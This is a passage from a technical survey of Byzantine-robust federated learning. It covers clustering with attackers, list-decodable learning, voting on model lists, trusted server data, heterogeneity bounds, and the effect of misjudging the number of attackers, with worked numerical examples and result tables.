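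For strongly convex losses, Werner and colleagues claim a rate of order 1/T and say that it follows from the same proof techniques, but they don't write out a proof. This rate describes the part of the error that shrinks as T grows. The attackers' term, β_iσΔ/√|B|, would shrink at the same rate only if the batch size |B| grew like T².

They also note that the noise disappears if a machine uses its whole dataset in every round. The loss f_i is then the average over that machine's own data, and all members of a cluster would need to have exactly the same minimiser. Machines that sample their data from the same distribution don't satisfy this, because their minimisers differ by about 1/√n. The floor can therefore disappear without contradicting the lower bound of order α/(p√n), which concerns the best model for the distribution.

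### Communication and the momentum variant

Federated-Clustering needs on the order of N² exchanges per round for N machines. In each round, 200 machines send each other 39,800 models and as many gradients, which is about 320 gigabytes for a 4-megabyte model. Every machine, including the attackers, also sees all the models. IFCA with three clusters sends 800 messages of the same size per round.

Werner and colleagues accept this drawback because a machine that joins the wrong group in one round can recover in the next by checking everyone's gradients at its new model. They contrast this with Myopic-Clustering, a simpler method in which each machine sends only the gradient at its own model. As the models approach their optima, all those gradients approach zero, and the clusters become impossible to tell apart.

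Momentum-Clustering reduces the number of exchanges to N per round. Each machine sends the server a running average of its recent gradients, and the server applies threshold clustering to these averages. Werner, He and colleagues had already combined thresholding with local momentum in *Towards Provably Personalized Federated Learning via Threshold-Clustering of Similar Clients*. The later theorem removes the condition on the batch size, and its attackers' term shrinks like T^(−1/4). As with local momentum in a single group, this relies on fresh data in every round.

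The theorem assumes that the averages from different clusters stay at least Δ apart in every round. But each machine computes its gradients at its own model, as in Myopic-Clustering, so the averages all approach zero as the models converge. The assumption cannot hold indefinitely, so the theorem doesn't establish that the attackers' term vanishes in the long run.

### The experiments

In simulated linear regressions with ten parameters and only nine data points per machine, Federated-Clustering beat training each machine alone, training one shared model, and IFCA. With four machines per cluster it did slightly worse than training with known clusters, and with 16 the two were almost identical.

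The main test on real data split MNIST among 300 machines in four equal clusters. One task rotated each cluster's digits by a different multiple of 90 degrees. The other shifted each cluster's labels by a different amount, so the correct answer for an image depended on the cluster. Ditto, one of the rival methods, pulls each machine's own model towards a shared one, and KNN mixes a shared model's predictions with those of similar local examples.

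| Method | Rotated digits | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 46.6% | 22.2% |
| KNN | 52.1% | 63.2% |
| IFCA | 54.6% | 65.4% |
| Ditto | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Each machine alone | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Federated-Clustering | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Known clusters | 84.7% | 85.1% |

Among the methods that were not given the clusters, only Federated-Clustering beat training alone. It achieved about 31% of the possible gain on the first task and 18% on the second. The gains were probably this small partly because, to save computation, the machines worked in 16 random subgroups per round, which left each machine with about four partners from its own cluster. The radius was the 20th percentile of the distances to the centre, since σ and Δ are unknown in practice.

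The test with attackers used the shifted labels and four clusters, each with 50 honest machines and 50 attackers. The attackers sent either very large gradients or gradients with the opposite sign. Federated-Clustering reached high accuracy under both attacks, while the single shared model did badly.

In this experiment, attackers made up half of all machines and each cluster only an eighth, so the theorem's condition on β_i fails unless its unspecified constant is at least four. The good result is probably due to the mild attacks. A very large gradient falls outside every ball and has no effect. The experiment did not test the attack that is worst according to the theory, in which attackers send gradients just inside the edge of a ball.

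## When attackers outnumber the smallest cluster

Once α reaches p, no algorithm can guarantee one accurate model per cluster. Useful guarantees are still possible if the algorithm may return extra models or the server holds some trusted data.

### A false cluster that looks like a true one

Suppose the honest clusters have 120, 50 and 20 machines, as before, but there are now 20 attackers. The model has one parameter, and the clusters' best models are 0, 5 and 10. The attackers invent data whose best model is 15 and then follow the protocol exactly. The server receives messages from four groups of 120, 50, 20 and 20 machines. It would receive the same messages if the group at 15 were honest and the group at 10 were the attackers.

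If an algorithm returns three models for four targets spaced 5 apart, at least one target is 2.5 or more from the nearest model. That target belongs to honest machines in at least one of the two situations. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by moving the false model further away. More data per machine and more rounds don't help, because they only make the false cluster clearer.

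With 60 attackers there can be three false clusters of 20, and the server then faces six plausible models for three real clusters.

### Returning a longer list

List-decodable learning lets the algorithm return a list of more models than there are clusters, as long as it contains a good model for each true cluster. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, for which Peter Elias proposed list decoding in 1957.

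A longer list is useful in federated learning because each honest machine can test the models on its own data. Suppose a machine averages 100 points with standard deviation 1, and its list contains its true model and a false one a distance of 1 away. The machine picks the wrong model only if its average is off by more than 0.5, which is five standard errors and happens about three times in ten million. Picking a false model that is much closer does little harm.

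The list can't be arbitrarily short. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that outliers can form copies of the smallest group, so the list needs at least

k + ε/min w_i

entries (rounded down), where the outlier fraction ε and the group weights w_i correspond to α and p_j. With 60 attackers and a smallest cluster of 20, the minimum is 3 + 3 = 6.

The algorithm returns a list of k + O(ε/w_low) entries. It requires a lower bound w_low on the smallest weight, but not the weights themselves or ε. If w_low is half the smallest weight, the number of entries beyond k can double.

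### How accurate the entries are

Below the limit, the error for group i is about ε/w_i when the groups are well separated. When outliers outnumber a group of Gaussian points with variance 1 in every direction, the error becomes

√log((ε + w_i)/w_i)

up to a constant. It grows very slowly. With three outliers per honest point the expression is 1.2, and with 99 it is 2.1. The best separate groups must be at least of order √log(1/w_low) apart.

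Before this result, the only efficient method with a guarantee was to run list-decodable mean estimation with the inlier fraction set to w_low. This method treats each honest group in turn as the inliers and all other points, including the other honest groups, as outliers. The error for every group is of order √log(1/w_low), and the list has on the order of 1/w_low entries.

The table applies both bounds to 250 machines, 60 of them attackers. Each machine sends the average of 100 points with standard deviation 1, and this averaging divides the errors by ten. All constants equal one, and w_low is the true smallest weight, 0.08.

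| Honest machines in cluster | Attackers per honest machine | Error, Dmitriev and colleagues | Error, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.159 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.089 | 0.159 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.118 | 0.159 |

The lists would have 6 and about 12 entries. With 100 parameters, a machine working alone has an error of about 1.0, so cooperation can reduce its error even in a cluster with three attackers per honest machine.

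A matching lower bound shows why the error can't be much smaller. Suppose the messages form one round Gaussian cloud centred at 0, and a true cluster contributes 1% of them. A cluster centred 1.5 standard deviations from the middle, in any direction, fits inside this cloud apart from about 1% of its own points. The attackers can supply the rest of the cloud, so the server can't tell in which direction the true centre lies. A list covering every direction would need a number of entries exponential in the number of parameters d, so a short list can't avoid the error. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that any algorithm with an error of lower order needs a list that is exponentially long in d or longer than any fixed power of (ε + w_i)/w_i.

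The main obstacle to using the result in federated learning is the number of points it requires, since each point is a machine. The Gaussian guarantee requires a number of points polynomial in dᵗ, where t grows like log(1/w_low). With d = 100 parameters and t = 4, dᵗ is already 100 million. A smaller t reduces the number of machines needed but raises the error to order ((ε + w_i)/w_i)^(1/t). Earlier hardness results suggest that efficient algorithms can't avoid this trade-off.

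### The two-stage method

The outer stage splits the data so that each true group ends up almost whole in one set, with few points from other groups. It starts by running list-decodable mean estimation with w_low, which gives up to 2/w_low rough centres. Around each centre it draws a small ball and one with three times the radius. (The full algorithm uses slabs along the lines between centres instead of balls.) It then repeats these steps:

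1. Find the centres whose large ball contains at most twice as many points as the small one, and choose the one with the fullest small ball.
2. Store the points in its large ball as a set.
3. Delete the points in its small ball from the data.

When no centre passes the test, all remaining points become the last set.

In a group of 100 points, a rough centre near the edge might have 30 points in its small ball and all 100 in its large ball, so it fails the test. A centre near the middle might have 98 and 100, and so pass. The large ball ensures that the set contains nearly the whole group. The factor of two limits double counting, because the algorithm deletes the points in the small ball and at most that many other points from the set stay in the data. The sets together contain at most n + O(εn) points, where n is the number of points in the data.

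The inner stage looks for a centre in each set without knowing what fraction of the set is honest, which no method could estimate because outliers can form a cluster of any size. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore try many guesses, from the lowest possible fraction up to a third, and run a list-decoding method with each. They go through the centres from the largest guess to the smallest, dropping any that lie too close to a centre already kept or have too few points nearby to justify the guess. If honest points dominate a set, a robust mean then replaces the rough centre, which restores the error of about ε/w_i for large groups.

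### Experiments on synthetic mixtures

Dmitriev and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. The seven groups had weights from 0.3 to 0.02 and lay at least 40 apart, and outliers made up 12% of the data. In the hardest attacks, the outliers formed three false clusters near the smallest group, each twice its size. These clusters lay in a ring around the group or in a line leading away from it.

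With the list limited to ten entries, the new method had a smaller error on the worst group than list-decodable mean estimation. It matched or beat k-means and a robust version of k-means, and did about as well as DBSCAN, a popular density-based clustering method with no such guarantee. The ten entries match the seven true and three false clusters. The worst case for these weights would need 13 entries, so the attack used the outliers less efficiently than it could have.

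In a second test, outliers made up 56% of the data, and w_low varied between 0.02 and 0.2. The new method's error on a group of weight 0.2 stayed roughly constant, while the earlier method's error grew as w_low fell further below the true weight. The new method also handled heavy-tailed data, which its Gaussian guarantee doesn't cover. But it has seven parameters, which Dmitriev and colleagues tuned by comparing about 250 configurations. A server facing real attackers couldn't check its choices against the true centres.

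### Training a list of models

Mean estimation takes a single step, whereas gradient descent takes many. If the server computed six candidate gradients for every model in every round, it would have about 60 million models after ten rounds, so it has to discard most of them along the way. In *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, AAAI 2025), the machines vote on which models to discard.

Their method concerns one honest group that may be in the minority, not several clusters. All honest machines sample their data from the same distribution and need the same model. They make up a fraction γ = 1 − α of the machines, and the server knows a lower bound on γ. It keeps a list of q models and repeats these steps:

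1. Pick one model from the list and one machine at random.
2. Let the machine train the model briefly on its own data, and add the result to the list.
3. Send all q + 1 models to every machine. Each honest machine votes for the one with the lowest loss on its validation data.
4. Delete the model with the fewest votes.

Among q + 1 models, one with more than m/(q + 1) votes can't come last. If all γm honest machines vote for the best model, the server therefore keeps it when γ > 1/(q + 1), which always holds for a list of q = ⌊1/γ⌋ models. With 35 machines, 14 of them honest, q = 2 is enough because 14 votes exceed 35/3. Honest votes may split between two models that are nearly equally good, but the server deletes only one model per round, so at least one of the two remains.

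The theorem assumes that the loss at every data point is λ-strongly convex and L-smooth, though the proof uses this only for the average loss. The gradient noise has variance at most σ². An honest machine's estimate of a model's loss is within h of the truth with probability at least r. If δ is the chance that voting fails in a given round, the best model's expected loss gap obeys

gapₜ ≤ (1 − λγ(1 − δ)/(Lq))·gapₜ₋₁ + 2h + σ²/(2L).

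The factor γ/q is the chance that a round is useful, meaning that the server picks both the best model and an honest machine. In other rounds the best model makes no progress, and voting may replace it with one that is worse by up to 2h. Iterating the inequality gives the error floor

q(4hL + σ²)/(2λγ(1 − δ)).

The printed theorem has 1 − δ in the numerator, which doesn't follow from the recursion but makes little difference when δ is small. The table shows the bound for λ = 1, L = 4 and negligible δ.

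| Honest machines | List length q | Factor per round | Floor on the loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.85 | 13h + 0.8σ² |
| 40% | 2 | 0.95 | 40h + 2.5σ² |
| 20% | 5 | 0.99 | 200h + 12.5σ² |

The proof counts gradient noise in every round, but the best model takes a noisy step only in useful rounds. Counting the noise only in those rounds would reduce its contribution to the floor to σ²/(2λ), or 0.5σ² in every row. This would still be the noise of a single machine's gradient, so adding machines would not average it out.

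The validation error h is a bigger problem. The longer preprint, *LiD-FL* (2024), shows that for losses between 0 and 1, a machine needs 2·log(2/(1 − r))/h² validation points. With 40% honest machines and r = 0.99, keeping the 40h part of the floor at 0.1 requires 1.7 million points on every machine. Bounding the difference between two losses measured on the same data, as in the analysis of iterative clustering, would probably require far fewer.

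The theorem also understates how many machines are needed. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the votes but drops a square. For 40% honest machines, r = 0.99, 100 rounds and a total failure probability of 5%, the printed condition requires about 70 machines, and the corrected one about 500.

The experiments went well even with only 35 machines. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on handwritten characters from 62 classes and tried six attacks. The table gives each method's test accuracy under the attack that was worst for it. For the voting method, this is the accuracy of the best model in the final list.

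| Attackers | Plain mean | Median | Geometric median | Norm-bounded mean | Voting on a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 14% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 55% |
| 80% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% |

The voting method did worse than the plain mean when 60% of the machines sent random Gaussian vectors, reaching 55% accuracy against the mean's 62%. This is probably because the random vectors largely cancel in an average, while voting uses one machine's work per round. Varying the list length between two and five hardly changed accuracy, but longer lists gave steadier results. Liu and colleagues also report good results for a neural network, but three of the competing methods have exactly the same figures at 80% attackers as at 60%, which looks like a copying error.

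Liu and colleagues leave the case where data differ between machines to future work. The voting argument seems to extend to several clusters, since the machines in each would vote for their own best model. With 250 machines and a smallest cluster of 20, that cluster's model would survive in a list of 12, twice the minimum of six. But the server would pick both that model and a machine from the cluster in only about one round in 150.

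### Trusted data at the server

The copying attack works because the server has no evidence about which machines are honest. A small set of clean data provides some evidence. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, cite a result that on the order of log K clean points are enough to pick a good entry from a list of K.

This works only if the attackers don't know the clean data. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the average of the clean data is 0.2. Attackers who know this can reflect the honest messages about 0.2, producing a second cluster at 0.4. Both clusters are equally far from the clean average, so the server can do no better than with the clean data alone. Honest machines that choose from a list face a similar risk. Attackers who know a machine's data can try to add the model that best fits those data to the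 list. The machine would then pick that model and do no better than if it had trained alone.

The server can also use trusted data from the start of training. In the method of Kritharakis and colleagues, it computes the loss of each machine's model on the trusted data, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages the models in the low group. Their argument is simplest when the server keeps only the model with the lowest trusted loss. That loss is at most the average trusted loss of the honest machines' models, whatever the attackers send. If the trusted loss is within h of the expected loss for every model, the new model's expected loss exceeds the average expected loss of the honest machines' models by at most 2h.

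For strongly convex losses and one exact gradient step of size 1/L, this gives a floor of 2hL/λ on the loss gap, or 8h in the example with λ = 1 and L = 4. This floor doesn't depend on the share of attackers, unlike the voting method's, which was 40h with 40% honest machines. Kritharakis and colleagues put h at order 1/M for M trusted points. However, an average of M losses is typically off by about 1/√M even at one fixed model, so 1/√M is a safer assumption.

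In the experiments, five of ten machines were attackers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy stayed at about 65% under all three attacks, compared with 67% without an attack. With the median, accuracy fell to 33% when attackers flipped labels and to 2% when they reversed the signs of their updates. The server's trusted set was as large as one machine's training set, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on that set alone.

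Most of the proved bounds are no better than what trusted data achieve alone. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) weights each machine by how much its gradient lowers the loss on the server's N trusted points. Its floor on the squared gradient norm contains a term of order 1/N, plus a term for differences between the honest machines' data. The first term corresponds to a distance from the optimum of order 1/√N, which is also the rate for training on the N points alone.

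The same comparison is sharper in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026), which scores compressed gradients by how well they align with the server's own gradient. The paper assumes that the squared distance between the server's gradient and the true one is at most A + B‖∇F(w)‖², with B < 1, and proves a floor on the squared gradient norm of at least 2A/(1 − B). If the server ignored all the machines and minimised its own loss, it would stop where its own gradient is zero. By the assumption, the squared norm of the true gradient there is at most A/(1 − B), which is at most half the floor.

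In practice the machines can still help when the trusted set is tiny. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, from the recordings of five hospitals. The trusted set at the server was 100 recordings from a public dataset. In one test, 80% of the hospitals sent the honest average multiplied by −0.5. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 with their method, compared with 0.83 without an attack. No earlier method scored above 0.13.

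Zhao and Wan use trusted data more sparingly. Their server filters the gradients, then identifies the few directions in which the remaining ones still vary too much, because attackers could be hiding there. It estimates the gradient from the trusted data in those directions and from the average of the remaining gradients in all others. With 10,000 parameters and 100 trusted points, using the trusted data alone gives an error of order √(10,000/100) = 10. If only ten directions are suspicious, they contribute an error of about √(10/100) = 0.32. Under bounded covariance, the method's error matches a lower bound that Zhao and Wan also prove.

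All these methods train a single model. For clustered learning, the server would need trusted data from every cluster, as in *EBS-CFL*. Trusted data from only the largest cluster could make results worse for the smallest. Suppose the best model is 0 for the largest cluster and 10 for the smallest, and the current model is 4. An honest machine in the smallest cluster sends a gradient that moves the model towards 10, which raises the loss on the largest cluster's trusted data, so the server gives that machine zero weight, as it would an attacker.

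## One shared model for honest machines whose data differ

The server can train one model for all machines instead of sorting them into clusters. The target w⋆ is then the minimiser of the honest machines' average loss F. The drawback is an error floor that comes from differences among the honest machines and remains however much data they hold.

### (G,B)-heterogeneity

Disagreement between honest machines is usually measured by (G,B)-heterogeneity, as in the breakdown of the aggregation error. Honest losses are (G,B)-heterogeneous if, at every model w, the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their average is at most G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖². At the best shared model w⋆, the honest gradients average to zero, so their mean squared norm is at most G².

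Many analyses set B to zero. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this excludes even least-squares regression. Suppose one machine holds a single data point with input 1 and label 0, so its loss is w²/2, and another holds a point with input 0 and label 1, so its loss is 1/2 for every w. Their gradients are w and 0, and the mean squared distance from the average is w²/4, which no constant G² can bound for all w. The average gradient is w/2, whose square is also w²/4, so the condition holds with equality when G = 0 and B = 1.

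If every honest loss is convex with curvature at most L_max, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with

G² = 2 × (the mean squared length of the honest gradients at w⋆) and B² = 2L_max/λ − 1.

For λ = 1 and L_max = 4, this gives B² = 7. Gaucher and colleagues find a smaller value when the honest losses have similar curvature. If the second-derivative matrices of any two honest machines differ by at most H, then B² = 2H²/λ² is enough. For H = 0.5 and λ = 1, this value is 0.5.

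### Why an unusual honest machine looks like an attacker

Suppose one hospital in a group treats only children, and its gradients point away from those of the other hospitals. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the server cannot tell whether such gradients come from valuable data that no other hospital has or from an attack.

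Robust rules therefore sometimes discard honest machines even when there are no attackers. If 11 machines report −1 and ten report +1, the mean is about −0.05 but the median is −1. Karimireddy and colleagues saw the same effect on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4%, about what a model would achieve by learning only the two or three most common digits.

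Attackers can exploit this with the mimic attack, in which every attacker sends exactly what one chosen honest machine sends. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original, and the copies give that machine's data too much weight. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST with five attackers among 25 machines. Krum, a rule by Blanchard and colleagues, selects the message closest to its nearest neighbours. Centred clipping caps each message's deviation from an earlier estimate at a fixed length, then averages the clipped messages.

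| Rule | Same data mix on all machines | Machines hold different digits | Different digits, with buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The plain mean does well because a few copies barely move an average, though a single attacker could still ruin it by sending a huge value. The last column uses bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose. Like the batching of Chen, Su and Xu, bucketing averages the inputs within groups of machines and applies the robust rule to those averages, but it chooses the groups at random. Averaging makes the honest inputs vary less, but one attacker can corrupt the average of its whole group.

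### What no algorithm can avoid

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a lower bound for B = 0, writing ζ² for G² and δ for the attacker fraction α. In the first of two possible worlds, all machines are honest. A fraction α of them have the loss λw²/2 − (G/√α)w, and the rest have λw²/2. The average loss is then λw²/2 − √α·Gw, whose minimum is at √α·G/λ. In the second world the unusual machines are attackers, and the honest machines' best model is 0. The server receives the same messages in both worlds, so its model is at least √α·G/(2λ) from the target in one of them. The loss there exceeds its minimum by at least

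αG²/(8λ).

The published proof has 1/4 instead of 1/8 because it drops the factor of one half in the quadratic loss, but the order is the same.

For ten unusual machines among 200, with G = λ = 1, the two targets are 0.224 apart and the unavoidable distance is 0.112. The distance grows with √α because, as with heavy-tailed data, a few machines with very large gradients can shift the average noticeably while adding little to the mean squared disagreement.

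If B is positive, Allouah and colleagues prove that attackers can do unlimited damage well before they reach half of all machines. Their construction relies on honest machines whose data barely constrain the model. Suppose that six of ten machines have flat losses, two have the loss w²/2, and two have (w − 100)²/2. Two of the ten are attackers. If they are the pair at 100, the honest machines' best model is 0, and if they are the pair at 0, it is 100. The ten losses are the same in both cases, so any answer is at least 50 away from one of these models. Replacing 100 with a larger number increases this error without limit.

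In both cases a quarter of the honest machines have some gradient g and the others have gradient zero. Their mean squared distance from the average is 3g²/16, and the squared average is g²/16. The example therefore satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B² = 3, however far apart the two optima are. With a general fraction α of attackers, the same calculation gives B² = (1 − 2α)/α. Solving for α gives the breakdown point

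α = 1/(2 + B²),

which is 20% for B² = 3. Below it, Allouah and colleagues prove that every algorithm has, on some problem in the class, a loss gap of at least

(G²/(8λ)) · α/(1 − (2 + B²)α).

### What gradient descent achieves

A robust rule with coefficient ν has an aggregation error e with e² ≤ ν(G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖²). For an L-smooth loss, a step of size 1/L changes F by at most (e² − ‖∇F(w)‖²)/(2L). Strong convexity also gives ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2λ(F(w) − F(w⋆)). If gapₜ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum after t rounds, combining these gives

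gapₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − (λ/L)(1 − νB²))·gapₜ + νG²/(2L),

and hence the floor νG²/(2λ(1 − νB²)), which Allouah and colleagues prove for all νB² < 1. With the smallest possible coefficient, ν = α/(1 − 2α), this is exactly four times their lower bound, and the condition νB² < 1 becomes α < 1/(2 + B²). The next table gives both bounds for 10% attackers, in units of G²/λ.

| B² | Breakdown point | Lower bound | Floor with the smallest ν |
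|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 11% | 0.125 | 0.5 |

No known rule reaches the smallest possible ν. A clipping rule from Gaucher and colleagues has ν = 2α/(1 − 3α), about twice the minimum when attackers are few. For B² = 2, its guarantee ends at 14% attackers, while a rule with the smallest ν would have a guarantee up to 25%. The factor 1 − νB² also slows convergence, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this slowdown.

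They compared the theory with experiments on logistic regression, giving each of ten honest machines images of only one digit. Every robust rule they tested failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of all machines. A breakdown point of 1/4 would correspond to B² = 2, but the exact B is hard to compute here, and a rule with a larger ν than necessary would also fail early. The experiment therefore supports a breakdown point below one half without confirming the formula. In a least-squares test, the upper bound followed the shape of the measured errors, but when more than a quarter of the machines were attackers, it exceeded the loss at the start of training and so gave no information.

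The floor disappears if G = 0, which means that all honest machines have the same best model, though their gradients may differ elsewhere. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for noisy gradients too, provided that B² is below a constant divided by α. They argue that the condition typically holds for models large enough to fit every machine's data. They note that, over a limited range of models, one can always choose a smaller B by allowing a larger G. The same problem therefore has several valid pairs of constants, each with its own floor and breakdown point.

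### Two quadratics that reach the upper bound

The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues matches the upper bound only for rules with nearly the smallest ν. Ruan and colleagues ask what happens with larger coefficients. They use two honest machines with the losses

f₁(w) = (λ + u)w²/2 + vw and f₂(w) = (λ − u)w²/2 − vw,

whose average is λw²/2, with its minimum at 0. Each gradient differs from the average gradient λw by uw + v, in opposite directions. A rule with coefficient ν may be wrong by up to √ν times this distance, so suppose that it returns

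λw − √ν(uw + v)

in every round. Gradient descent then settles where this is zero, at w = √ν·v/(λ − √ν·u).

Ruan and colleagues choose u = (√3/2)Bλ and v = G/2, which satisfies (G,B)-heterogeneity. For λ = G = B = 1 and ν = 0.25, the model settles at 0.44, with a loss gap of 0.097. The upper bound is 0.167. A better choice closes the difference. The condition allows any u and v with

(u/(Bλ))² + (v/G)² ≤ 1.

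Taking u = √ν·B²λ and v = G√(1 − νB²) puts the final model as far from 0 as possible. In the example, the model ends at 0.577 and the loss gap is 0.167. In general, the loss gap is νG²/(2λ(1 − νB²)), which is exactly the upper bound for gradient descent. This choice therefore proves the factor 1/(1 − νB²) as νB² approaches one. The published choice does not, because its loss gap stays finite in that limit.

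This construction contains no attackers. The error comes from a rule that is as inaccurate as its coefficient permits, so no analysis using only ν can prove a lower error floor. An actual rule, such as the trimmed mean, may have a smaller error than its coefficient suggests.

### What momentum removes

When machines compute gradients on random batches of data, the noise adds to the disagreement that attackers can exploit. If the batch gradient on one machine has variance σ², Ruan and colleagues prove a loss-gap floor of order

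ν(G² + σ²)/(λ(1 − νB²)).

With local momentum, the noise term shrinks like 1/T over T rounds, leaving an error floor of νG²/(λ(1 − νB²)). One displayed equation in the paper swaps G and B by mistake. For descent without momentum, a construction similar to the two quadratics proves that the σ² term is unavoidable for some rule with the given ν.

The guarantee with momentum has much worse constants. Its proof requires νB² < 1/56, whereas full-gradient descent needs only νB² < 1. With 10% attackers and the smallest possible ν, the momentum condition becomes B² < 0.14. At B = 0, the floor in the detailed theorem is 56νG²/λ, which is 112 times the floor for exact gradients. These large constants are probably an artifact of the proof. When Ruan and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with four attackers among 17 machines, momentum helped under all three attacks. The results still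 fell short of training on the honest machines alone, as expected from the G² term.

### Fewer rounds do not mean a lower floor

Gaucher and colleagues study two ways to converge in fewer rounds. One is acceleration, which combines information from successive steps instead of following only the latest gradient. The other uses a loss F̂ that the server can evaluate by itself, such as the loss on a small dataset or that of one trusted machine. In each round the server computes the robustly combined gradient g at the current model wₜ and approximately minimises

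F̂(w) + ⟨g − ∇F̂(wₜ), w⟩ + ‖w − wₜ‖²/(2η).

The middle term replaces the slope of F̂ at wₜ with g, so F̂ contributes only its curvature. The minimum of F̂ may be far from w⋆. The closer the curvature of F̂ is to that of F, the longer the steps the server can safely take. If the two second-derivative matrices differ by at most H, the number of rounds grows with H/λ instead of L/λ. (The paper writes Δ for H, but this Δ is not the separation between clusters.) For machines that sample from the same distribution, H shrinks like 1/√n, so more data per machine also reduces the number of rounds.

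The table compares the methods for L/λ = 100 and H/λ = 10, with all constants set to one and B as large as the assumptions allow.

| Method | Rounds grow like | Example | Tolerated attackers, up to order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L/λ | 100 | λ/L | 1% |
| Similar losses | H/λ | 10 | (λ/H)² | 1% |
| Acceleration | √(L/λ) | 10 | (λ/L)^1.5 | 0.1% |
| Acceleration and similar losses | √(H/λ) | 3 | (λ/L)² | 0.01% |

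All four methods have a floor of the same order, αG²/(λ(1 − 2α)), when the aggregation rule is close to the best possible. They differ in how the server moves, but any of them can stop wherever the combined gradient is zero, and attackers determine where that is. Several earlier analyses of acceleration had a floor √(L/λ) times higher, so keeping the floor unchanged is still an improvement. However, acceleration lowers the tolerance for attackers. In this example, a method that combines acceleration with similar losses has a guarantee only for about one attacker in 10,000 machines.

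In logistic regression experiments on MNIST with 40 honest machines and one attacker, ordinary descent was much slower than the new methods, and the loss levelled off above its minimum. In further tests, the method that uses similar losses without acceleration was about as robust as ordinary descent, and both withstood more attackers than the accelerated methods.

### Misjudging the number of attackers

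*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) extends the problem of choosing a trimming level to robust rules in general. The server uses a rule set to handle f̂ attackers when there are actually f.

If f̂ is at least f, they prove that the loss gap can be as large as

f̂G²/(2λ(m − f − f̂))

for any rule that withstands f̂ attackers, where m is the number of machines. For B = 0 and f̂ = f, this equals the floor of Allouah and colleagues with the smallest ν.

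The proof uses the fact that such a rule must ignore any f̂ machines that disagree with the rest when the rest all agree. Suppose that m = 16 and f̂ = f = 4, and that the best model is −1 for four honest machines and 0 for the other eight. The four attackers behave like the eight, so twelve machines send identical messages. The rule must return their common message, because these twelve could be all the honest machines, in which case that message would be the exact average. The model therefore goes to 0, although the best shared model for the honest machines is −1/3. The same argument shows why overestimating f can increase the error. With no attackers and f̂ = 7, a rule must ignore seven dissenting honest machines out of 16. The median always ignores such a minority, because it withstands any minority of attackers.

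If f̂ is smaller than f, the error under some rules can grow without limit. For example, if a trimmed mean trims too few values, attackers who raise their values every round can push the model arbitrarily far from the optimum.

Chen, Zhang and Huang trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 machines and a trimmed mean. The attackers sent random Gaussian vectors. The table shows test accuracy; random guessing would give 10%.

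| Estimated attackers f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 77.7% | 49.8% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, allowing for one too few is far worse than allowing for three too many. Allowing for seven attackers when there are none lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points if the honest machines have similar data and by 22 if their data are very different. With very different data and an allowance for four attackers (f̂ = 4), accuracy is higher when there are four attackers than when there are none, probably because trimming then removes mostly the attackers' noise instead of honest gradients.

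### A shared model or one model per cluster

For two clusters, G follows directly from their sizes. Suppose that a fraction q of the honest machines need one model and the rest need another, a distance Δ away, and that all losses are quadratic with curvature λ. At any model, the gradients of the two groups differ by λΔ. Their mean squared distance from the average is therefore q(1 − q)λ²Δ², the same everywhere, so B = 0. If each machine's gradient also has sampling noise with variance σ²/n, then on average

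G² = σ²/n + q(1 − q)λ²Δ².

With the smallest ν, the shared model is at most √ν·G/λ from w⋆. As the machines collect more data, the noise term in G² goes to zero, but the other term does not.

In an example with 200 machines, ten are attackers and the honest machines form clusters of 170 and 20. The model has one parameter, and λ = σ = Δ = 1. The shared model's target is 0.105 from the large cluster's optimum and 0.895 from the small cluster's. The last column of the table gives the trimmed-mean floor for the small cluster when all ten attackers join it, with constants set to one.

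| Points per machine | Shared model: distance from w⋆ | Shared model: distance from the small cluster's best model | Separate models: distance from the small cluster's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.97 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.97 | 0.0056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.97 | 0.0006 |

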